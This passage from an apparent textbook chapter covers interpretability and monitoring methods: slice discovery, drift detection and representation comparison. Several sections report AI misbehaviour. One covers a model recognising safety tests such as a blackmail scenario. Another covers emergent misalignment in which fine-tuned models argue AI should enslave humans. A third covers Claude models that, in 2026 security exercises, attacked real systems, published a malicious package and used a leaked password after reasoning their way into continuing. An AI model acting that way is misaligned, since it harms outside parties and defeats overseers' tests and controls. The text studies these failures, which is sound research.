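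Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, is harder to check because nobody can observe it. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better there than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. In one test, the model is told that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. During one run, the model did not blackmail him or mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

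They took 50 random tokens from each response, had a language model grade the description of each one, and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they applied the method to 50 transcripts of real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

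Two out of 50 is 4%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so evaluations with rates just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Rare grading errors also add up, because a response counts if any of 50 tokens qualifies. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently, it would wrongly flag almost 5% of responses. Two of the researchers agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 descriptions, which is good but doesn't rule out an error rate that small. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response.

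Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure changes as it should. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though some differences were within noise. Steering the model with a vector for being tested raised the measure, and steering the other way lowered it. The rewriting also changed the text, so a reader who only recognised exam-style questions would show the same pattern. Some descriptions do refer to format, such as a "GPQA-style question". Steering keeps the prompt fixed, so it is better evidence that the descriptions respond to the activations, though it doesn't show that the same signal affects the model's behaviour in an ordinary run.

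An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could then work out something it had not considered while responding, and that it might not answer honestly. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the autoencoder is more accurate. The researchers recommend using the autoencoder's results only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

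In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues described earlier, the text alone cannot reveal the change, because the researchers altered the activations of one of nine sentences and left the words as they were. When they made the change at layer 0, the early gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers had mostly closed by the end of pretraining, with the probe right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%. But when they made the change at layer 6, the same pretrained model was right in only 37.7% of trials and the probe in 83.1%. How well a model can report on its own activations therefore depends heavily on the layer where the change is made.

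The probe had an advantage, since it learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no examples. The changes were also artificial and very large, with an added vector four times as long as a typical activation. The probes could also be brittle. In untrained networks, a probe located the change in new numbered sentences 21–29% of the time, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the numbering.

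## Tracing failures to their causes

A failure first appears in a model's output, for example as a missed diagnosis or a reply in the wrong language. To find the cause inside the model, researchers compare its representations of failed examples with those of similar examples it handled well. A difference suggests a possible cause. They then test it on new cases, or alter it and check whether the failure goes away. The successes need to resemble the failures closely. If every failure is a long contract and every success is a short email, their activations will differ because of length and topic, whatever caused the failures.

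### A weak group behind a good average

Failures are often concentrated in one kind of input, which researchers call a slice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The models had learned to look for a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

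Suppose that such a model is right on 95% of 1,000 X-rays.

| Group | X-rays | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A tenth of the X-rays account for 80% of the errors. Researchers can easily make this table if the hospital's records show who had a drain. Otherwise, they have to find the group from the images themselves, a task called slice discovery.

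### How Domino finds a slice

Domino works in three steps, and a fourth confirms the result.

1. Embed each image with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or with a similar model for medical data.
2. Cluster the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the failing model's predictions.
3. Describe each cluster. Average its embeddings, subtract the average for its most common class, and choose the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.
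4. Apply the clusters to images that played no part in steps 2 and 3, and check that they pick out the same weak group.

In the second step, each cluster j has a normal distribution of embeddings and its own proportions of labels and predictions. For an image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the cluster's score is

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The setting γ determines how much the errors count. Suppose the model calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung healthy, and the X-ray's embedding fits two equally large clusters equally well. Both clusters contain the same share of collapsed lungs, but the model calls 40% of the images in the first cluster healthy and only 2% of those in the second. With γ = 0, the X-ray is equally likely to belong to either cluster. With γ = 1, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the first, and with γ = 2 they are 400 to 1. A high γ produces clusters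 with consistent errors, but the images in them may have little else in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group the model performed poorly on. Domino found the group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first among thousands was the group's name or a synonym in 35–41% of settings, depending on the kind of group.

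Searching the failing model's own activations often worked poorly. For trained models on photographs, using these activations instead of CLIP's embeddings lowered the share of correct images among a cluster's ten most typical by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading correlation, such as the one with chest drains, because a model that relies on drains has to represent them. A model may fail on a rare disease because it never learned to represent what makes the disease different. For failures caused by correlations, grouping the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. In the X-ray example, the group of collapsed lungs that the model called healthy would already include the 40 missed cases without drains.

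### Newer methods

*Domino* started a line of work that tries to make the groups easier to understand. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that CLIP's embeddings mix many attributes, so a cluster may form around an attribute unrelated to the task. It therefore names the attributes first and then groups the images by them.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then classify the image from those concepts alone. It clusters a model's errors by the model's concept predictions. For each dataset, the table shows the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belonged to a known weak group, averaged over the groups.

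| Dataset | K-means | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 9% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Faces with unusual attributes | 12% | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 15% | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 8% | 50% | 41% | 100% |

K-means, which clusters the embeddings without using the errors, almost always failed. A cluster's ten most typical images can also overstate how much of the cluster belongs to the weak group. In the bird dataset, 62% of Domino's top ten belonged to that group, but only 24% of its whole cluster did, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE.

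CB-SLICE had an important advantage in these tests because the researchers had included the relevant attributes, such as the bird's background, in its list of concepts. It can't identify a cause that isn't on the list. For a concept on the list, changing its predicted value shows whether the classification depends on it. This can correct an obvious but incomplete explanation. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. One group of errors also involved wrong predictions of "medium size", a concept strongly associated with water birds. By comparison, Domino's description of one group of misclassified women was "man".

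In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a slice. They used activations from Llama-3.1-8B on online comments. A small neural network learned to recognise comments that readers had marked with "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy, using 250 of the more than 12,000 available labels. A linear classifier reached 83.0% accuracy after 1,000 labels on sparse autoencoder features, compared with 81.0% after 3,500 labels on the raw activations. These figures measure how well the method learns to recognise a group that people have already defined, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

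### Confirming a slice

A search through many groups will find some that look weak by chance. If a model makes random errors on 5% of examples, about one in every 85 groups of 50 examples will have an accuracy of 86% or less, so a search of 200 such groups would find two or three. On fresh data, their accuracy should return to about 95%, while that of a truly weak group should stay low.

Repantis (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built this check into a procedure called JANUS. It creates decoys by shuffling the labels that say which examples have a property, then measures how large a difference in error rates arises by chance. JANUS confirms a pattern only if it passes a threshold based on these decoys and recurs in held-out examples. On samples from two language benchmarks, an older method called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no patterns among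 the properties tested. Repantis cautions that the samples could not rule out real differences. In simulations without any real patterns, JANUS also gave more false findings than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, depending on the number of decoys.

The number of failure clusters is also weak evidence that a model's failures are diverse, because more errors give the clustering method more points to divide, which could by itself produce more clusters. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.864 between a language model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways.

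A confirmed slice shows where a model fails but not why. Patients without a drain may have smaller lung collapses that are harder to see. The missing drain would then be correlated with the errors without causing them. Researchers could compare patients with equally severe collapses, or digitally remove the drain from X-rays the model classifies correctly. If the model then misses those collapses, it was relying on the drain.

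### From a direction to the training data

Some failures affect a model's general character instead of its behavior on one kind of input. In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a description of the trait. The vector is the difference in mean activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Researchers can use it to steer the model away from the trait or to monitor the model.

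Researchers can use the same vector to score training data. They project the activations for a training response onto the vector to get a score, then subtract the score of the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose the vector represents cruelty. If a villain's speech in a story scores 5 and the model's own version scores 4.5, training on the speech should change little. Medical advice that scores 3 where the model's own answer scores −1 is more worrying. The difference only predicts the effect of training, so researchers have to train on the data to find out whether the trait changes.

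Such directions may help to explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, it gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied this effect in GPT-4o by comparing sparse autoencoder features across models. They found a "toxic persona" feature and showed that steering the model with it could control the misaligned behaviour.

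Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field, so that differences due to the subject would cancel out. The harmful data made 17–35% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% for the good data. They then looked for features that were more active in the copy trained on harmful advice than in the other copy.

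Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 that seemed relevant from their descriptions, and steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. Random features from the same lists almost never had this effect. The amount a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly steering with it affected behaviour, so the largest difference between two models may not be the cause of a failure.

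The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned model. Suppressing the feature in that model would test this more directly. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing one feature lowered the rate to about 1%. But suppressing the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, so fine-tuning probably works partly through other features.

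A direction found in a misaligned model may also describe the result of training without having contributed to that result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by extracting the directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares their effects with those of matched random directions.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features to their source. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature, a method much like projecting training examples onto a persona vector. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination. When they trained the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, 21 became more active, so the scores predicted the direction of the internal change.

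They were much worse at predicting behaviour. For three features, the researchers selected documents and lightly edited them into answers to prompts. Training on these never made more than 4.6% of answers misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore affected misalignment.

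None of this shows that the web documents created the features. The models' original training data are not public, so nobody knows whether the data included those documents. Even if they did, a document can activate a feature that the model learned from other data. Training a model from scratch without such documents would test this directly, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do so.

### Why Claude replied in Russian

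Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with a natural language autoencoder. One prompt that received a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the word was not necessary for the failure. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations referred to Russian even before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

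The same pattern appeared in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be checking for signs that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected the cause was fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such data.

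This is good evidence, because the researchers predicted a specific and unusual error before they found it. In its public summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic goes further and says the data caused the behaviour. To establish that, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning without the faulty examples and see whether the foreign replies disappeared. The paper reports no such experiment. It is also unclear how much the autoencoder was needed. A program that compared the languages of prompts and responses could have found the same data, although someone would have had to think of running it.

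In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and they suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. A separate method, which estimates how features influence the output, also indicated that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the calculator's. This agreement makes a plan to deceive a less likely explanation.

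### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. The model then used a password leaked by one of those machines to enter a real company's database.

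Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated, as Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied too much on the models' statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each action's output in isolation, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1%.

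To test what influenced the models, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue from that point.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the system is real | It says the system may be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acts outside its test environment in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is on the public internet | It never uploads the package by the original route |
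| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | It accesses the company's system in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The original transcript could not show whether Opus 4.7 was mistaken about the company being real or about having permission. In these tests, the model already knew that the company was real, and more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission changed its behavior. Mythos 5, by contrast, often continued even when it acknowledged that the system might be real. Its own preceding turns also seem to have influenced it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more of the model's turns followed. One limitation is that each run began with the model's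 earlier harmful actions already in the transcript, which may have encouraged it to continue.

The evidence from activations was weaker. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a natural language autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. This percentage is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for exercises that were simulated. Some descriptions also contained the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so they may only have summarised its text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

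The edits show what influenced the models during the incidents, but not why training made them behave this way. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found mild examples in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. If training had consistently rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen. Mythos 5 also justified reckless actions by saying that a website was simulated, and did so more often than most other recent models. In training the website really was simulated, so the model may have learned to assume this elsewhere. But that behaviour also became less common during training, and Anthropic identified no single root cause.

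Its best evidence about training comes from an experiment with two branches of the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. One branch became the released model, and the other received more training on tasks that reward respecting limits, for example by giving up when a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the starting version averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other branch 2.8.

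The comparison is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, though with one training run per branch, some of the difference may be chance. It doesn't show what caused the habit, because training can reduce a habit regardless of its cause. Anthropic had removed some early tasks of this kind before releasing Mythos 5, and thinks their removal probably contributed to the model's behaviour. But it had also changed the rewards at the same time to discourage unnecessary questions. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would have to make each change on its own, repeat the training several times, and test the resulting models on the kind of exercise that went wrong.

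## Detecting drift in the inputs

A network that worked well in testing can fail later because its inputs have changed. Developers often can't measure its accuracy straight away, since someone has to supply the right answers first. But they can record activations immediately, so many monitoring systems compare the activations for recent inputs with those for a reference set from a period when the network worked well. This comparison requires the network to stay the same, because an update can change the activations even for identical inputs.

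### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y the right answer. Suppose the pairs (x, y) follow distribution p in the reference period and q now.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to each input doesn't, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). The Gemini probes that failed on very long prompts had met a covariate shift.
- **Label shift:** the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). During an epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but their symptoms are the usual ones.
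- **Concept shift:** the inputs stay the same and the right answers change, so q(x, y) = p(x) q(y | x).

Concept shift can occur without changing the activations. Suppose a shop trains a model to answer customers' questions, then shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The right answer to "Can I return shoes I bought three weeks ago?" changes from yes to no. If customers keep asking the same questions, the network computes the same activations as before, so no detector that uses only activations can find the shift, however many questions it processes.

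### Mahalanobis distance for single inputs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual one activation z is compared with the reference set:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each deviation by the coordinate's standard deviation before combining them. With standard deviations of 4 and 1, a point 4 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first coordinate and 4 if it lies along the second. Directions with almost no variance can dominate the distance, so researchers often apply the same shrinkage to Σ as in linear discriminant analysis.

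A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances in the reference set. It flags about 5% of ordinary inputs, so the evidence of drift is a rise in that share, not a single flagged input. Without drift, about 50 of 1,000 independent inputs should exceed the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 90 do, the inputs have probably changed.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

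Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a whole batch of recent activations with a reference batch. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. The usual estimate is

MMD² = mean κ within the reference batch + mean κ within the recent batch − 2 × mean κ between the batches,

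leaving out each point's similarity to itself. If both batches come from the same distribution, the estimate averages zero.

Suppose, for example, that each activation is a single number, the reference batch is 0, 1 and 2, and the recent batch is 5, 6 and 7. The median of the 15 distances is 4, so σ = 4. Within each batch, the distances of 1, 1 and 2 give similarities of 0.779, 0.779 and 0.368, which average 0.642. The nine similarities between the batches average 0.016. The estimate is therefore 0.642 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.016, or about 1.25.

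A permutation test shows whether 1.25 is surprisingly large. If there has been no shift, the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary, and any other division of the six points would have been equally likely. There are 20 ways to divide them into two labelled batches of three. Only the original division and the same division with the labels swapped give 1.25, and the others give at most 0.05. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so the result is not significant at the 5% level even though the batches are far apart. Batches of three can never reach that level with this test, but with four points in each batch there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

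Real batches can be divided in too many ways to try them all. Researchers usually draw between 100 and 1,000 random shuffles and recalculate MMD² for each, according to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022). *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) sets the threshold at the α(B + 1)-th largest of all B + 1 values, where B is the number of shuffles, α is the false-alarm rate, and α(B + 1) is rounded up. For 199 shuffles and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth largest of 200 values.

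The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% at any sample size if the pooled inputs are exchangeable when there is no shift. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that inputs are exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the inputs are messages from conversations, a researcher should shuffle whole conversations, as in the clustered bootstrap.

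### A classifier that tells the batches apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test that needs no kernel.

1. Take equal numbers of reference and recent activations, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
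5. Compare this accuracy with guessing. Without a shift, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

With 200 test examples, the accuracy has to exceed about 56% to be significant at the 5% level. The accuracy also indicates how large the shift is, since at 51% the classifier can hardly distinguish the batches, and at 95% they barely overlap.

### What affects a detector's power

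A test's power is its chance of detecting a real shift. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the power of the classifier test, based on the classifier's true accuracy and the number of test examples. If the true accuracy is 55%, the power is about 41% with 200 test examples and 94% with 1,000. Training on more of the data may improve the classifier, but it leaves fewer examples for the test.

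Irrelevant dimensions reduce the power of distance-based methods. Suppose every coordinate has a variance of 1 and a shift moves the mean of one coordinate by 1. In ten dimensions, the average squared distance between a reference point and a recent one rises from 20 to 21, while individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 9. In 4,096 dimensions, the average rises from 8,192 to 8,193 and the standard deviation is about 181, so the same shift is much harder to detect.

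*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares detectors on two image datasets altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class, among other changes. The table shows the share of shifts each detector found at the 5% significance level.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
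| Image classifier's output probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, 32 dimensions, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate tests compare one coordinate at a time, with a Bonferroni correction. Tests on the ten output probabilities worked best overall, although the probabilities contain far less information than the pixels. With 1,000 images, these tests detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones.

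The choice of layer and embedding model limits which changes any test can find. If an embedding model gives polite and rude versions of a complaint the same vector, no test on its embeddings can detect that customers have become ruder. A change along a direction with little variance may also be too small to detect, especially if massive activations dominate the distances. Testing the output layer is sensible for finding shifts that affect a model's predictions, but it may miss input changes that the model ignores.

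### Monitoring every day

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on about one drift-free day in 20, or about 18 a year. The Bonferroni correction could prevent this, but only if the researcher knows the number of tests in advance. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem in systems where a language model judges outputs. On two datasets, a z-test repeated on a moving window raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams without drift. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking, did so in 3%.

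Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, build such a test as a betting game. Before each new input X, the monitor chooses a function f that it expects to be higher after a shift, such as the score of a classifier trained on earlier inputs. The return r is f(X) minus the average of f over a calibration set of normal inputs. The monitor starts with M = 0 and updates it by

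new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr),

where λ is small enough to keep the second factor positive. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

Without a shift, r averages about zero, so M grows by about 1 per input on average and takes an average of at least about 1,000 inputs to reach 1,000. After a shift, the growth compounds. If λr is 0.2 at every step, M passes 1,000 after 29 inputs. For a monitor that checks one daily summary, setting 1/α to 3,650 gives an average of at least ten years until a false alarm, although one can still come earlier.

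This guarantee is approximate because the calibration set is finite, but in the experiments 30 examples were enough. The monitor can keep changing f as it learns from the stream, as long as it doesn't use the calibration set to choose f. Users therefore don't have to choose in advance between a narrow measure that may miss the shift and a broad one that reacts slowly. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes doctors' notes, adaptive monitors found shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

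### Do alarms coincide with worse performance?

Three studies from 2026 compared drift signals with changes in performance. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) monitored four networks that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. For each recording, they calculated the Mahalanobis distances from the network's 1,024-dimensional embedding to the real and to the synthetic training examples. The monitor flagged unfamiliar recordings, which were far from both groups, and ambiguous ones, which were close to both.

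The table shows results for two of the networks, which have the same design but different training data. The error rate is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the network makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Training data | Test data | Error rate | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 1.4% | 21.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 17.5% | 20.3% |
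| ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | 7.3% | 58.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 18.2% | 95.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 4.4% | 81.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 18.2% | 79.5% |

Alarms were a poor guide to overall performance. When the network trained on the 2019 data was tested on the newer benchmark, its error rate rose more than twelvefold, but the share of flagged recordings fell slightly. For the network trained on ASVspoof 5, most recordings were flagged even on its own benchmark, where it made few errors. Prokeš and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in the real speech, probably caused by different audio compression and recording conditions.

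The monitor was much better at catching one dangerous error, accepting synthetic speech as real. On In-the-Wild, the network trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 61.7% of the synthetic recordings, but only 0.02% were both accepted by the network and left unflagged by the monitor. The monitor flagged 79.5% of all recordings, which people would then have to review. Flagging the same share at random would have left about 13% of the synthetic recordings accepted and unflagged, so the monitor did pick out the dangerous ones.

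Drift detection was also unreliable for models of computer code. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, studied five models on seven tasks. On one set of Python programs, a change in syntactic structure lowered classification accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Nine detectors had average AUROCs below 0.59 for this kind of shift. These averages cover all the classification datasets, including one where the same kind of shift slightly improved accuracy, so they don't show how well the detectors worked where accuracy fell most.

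These AUROCs measure how well a detector recognises a single shifted program. Comparing batches of programs can reveal a much weaker signal. With 500 reference programs and 500 recent ones, an AUROC of 0.585, the best of the nine averages, would be more than four standard deviations above chance. Such a detector could therefore show that the programs had changed without identifying which ones.

Alarms coincided better with failures in another task, finding code that matches a description. Changes to names and other tokens lowered the ranking score by 12 to 41 points, and the model's own matching score detected the changed programs with an AUROC of 0.87. Shi and colleagues also found that the activations for original and shifted code were less similar where performance fell on every measure (average cosine 0.940) than elsewhere (0.982). This comparison requires matched pairs of programs or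 class labels, which a deployed monitor usually lacks.

In its toxicity study, *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared the frequencies of short character sequences in old and new comments, with an alarm threshold of 0.30. This general alarm did not go off even as the number of missed toxic comments rose.

| Shift | General drift score | Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments |
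|---|---|---|
| Earlier to later Civil Comments | 0.078 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Jigsaw to DynaHate | 0.280 | 13.1 percentage points |

Part of the rise on Civil Comments may be label shift, with toxic comments becoming more common, because the model still detected 84.5% of them, close to the 85% target used to set its decision threshold. On DynaHate it detected only 71.1%, a clear failure. The general alarm would have gone off there if its threshold had been slightly lower, and two signals that don't need labels, the model's uncertainty and its average toxicity score, did set off their alarms. Neither did so on Civil Comments, where the alarms came from human annotations of attacks on identity groups and from labelled errors. The study doesn't show whether a general monitor based on embeddings would have done better than one based on characters.

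### From an alarm to a diagnosis

To find out what changed, a researcher can rank recent inputs by how confidently a classifier assigns them to the recent batch, then examine the highest-ranked ones. Rabanser and colleagues did this after their tests found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Many of the top images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set but were more open and centred in the test set. The difference was real but did not reduce the image classifier's accuracy. In another dataset, photographing objects from the opposite side also caused a clear shift without reducing accuracy.

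*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises monitors based on shift alone for raising alarms over such harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the highest-ranked inputs and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This finds new kinds of failure efficiently, but these inputs are the most unusual, so the model's error rate on them can greatly exaggerate the overall harm.

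Estimating the overall error rate requires labels for a random sample of recent inputs. For a single check with n labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

true error rate ≤ sample error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a model gets 20 of 200 sampled inputs wrong, its true error rate is at most 18.7% with 95% confidence. Repeated checks need a wider, sequential version of the bound. Random labels can also reveal concept shift, because someone who knows the shop's new return policy would mark the old answers as wrong.

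*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bound to decide when a model should stop answering and hand cases to people. On medical images from a sequence of hospitals, the system had no violations of its safety limit, compared with seven for a version without the bound and 46 for one that raised alarms but took no action.

True labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with labels from another model. They estimate the error rate from the model-made labels, then correct it by the difference between the error rates under true and model-made labels on the inputs that have both. The correction removes the bias even if the labelling model is poor, but a better labelling model gives earlier alarms.

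In a test of the method, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error since the start of monitoring passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, and at about step 500 when labels from another model were added. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step 450, about 170 steps after the error passed the limit.

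## Comparing representations between models and across updates

When developers train a model further or replace it, comparing the old and new activations directly may be meaningless, because coordinate 7 in one network need not correspond to coordinate 7 in the other. The two networks may also differ in width.

If we rotate all of a layer's activations and build the opposite rotation into the weights applied to them, the network's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones. Two training runs could therefore learn the same features but represent them in different coordinates. To account for this, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network, such as which texts lie close together.

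### Linear CKA and orthogonal Procrustes

Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same n texts in the same order, with the column means subtracted. The most widely used measure of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To see what this measures, make a table of the dot products between every pair of texts in each network. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are identical apart from scale.

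Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection R that brings one network's activations, X, as close as possible to another's, Y, by minimising ‖XR − Y‖. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. The remaining distance measures how different the networks are, and R translates vectors from the first network's coordinates into the second's.

For example, suppose that network B represents four texts exactly as network A does, but turned by 90 degrees.

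| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

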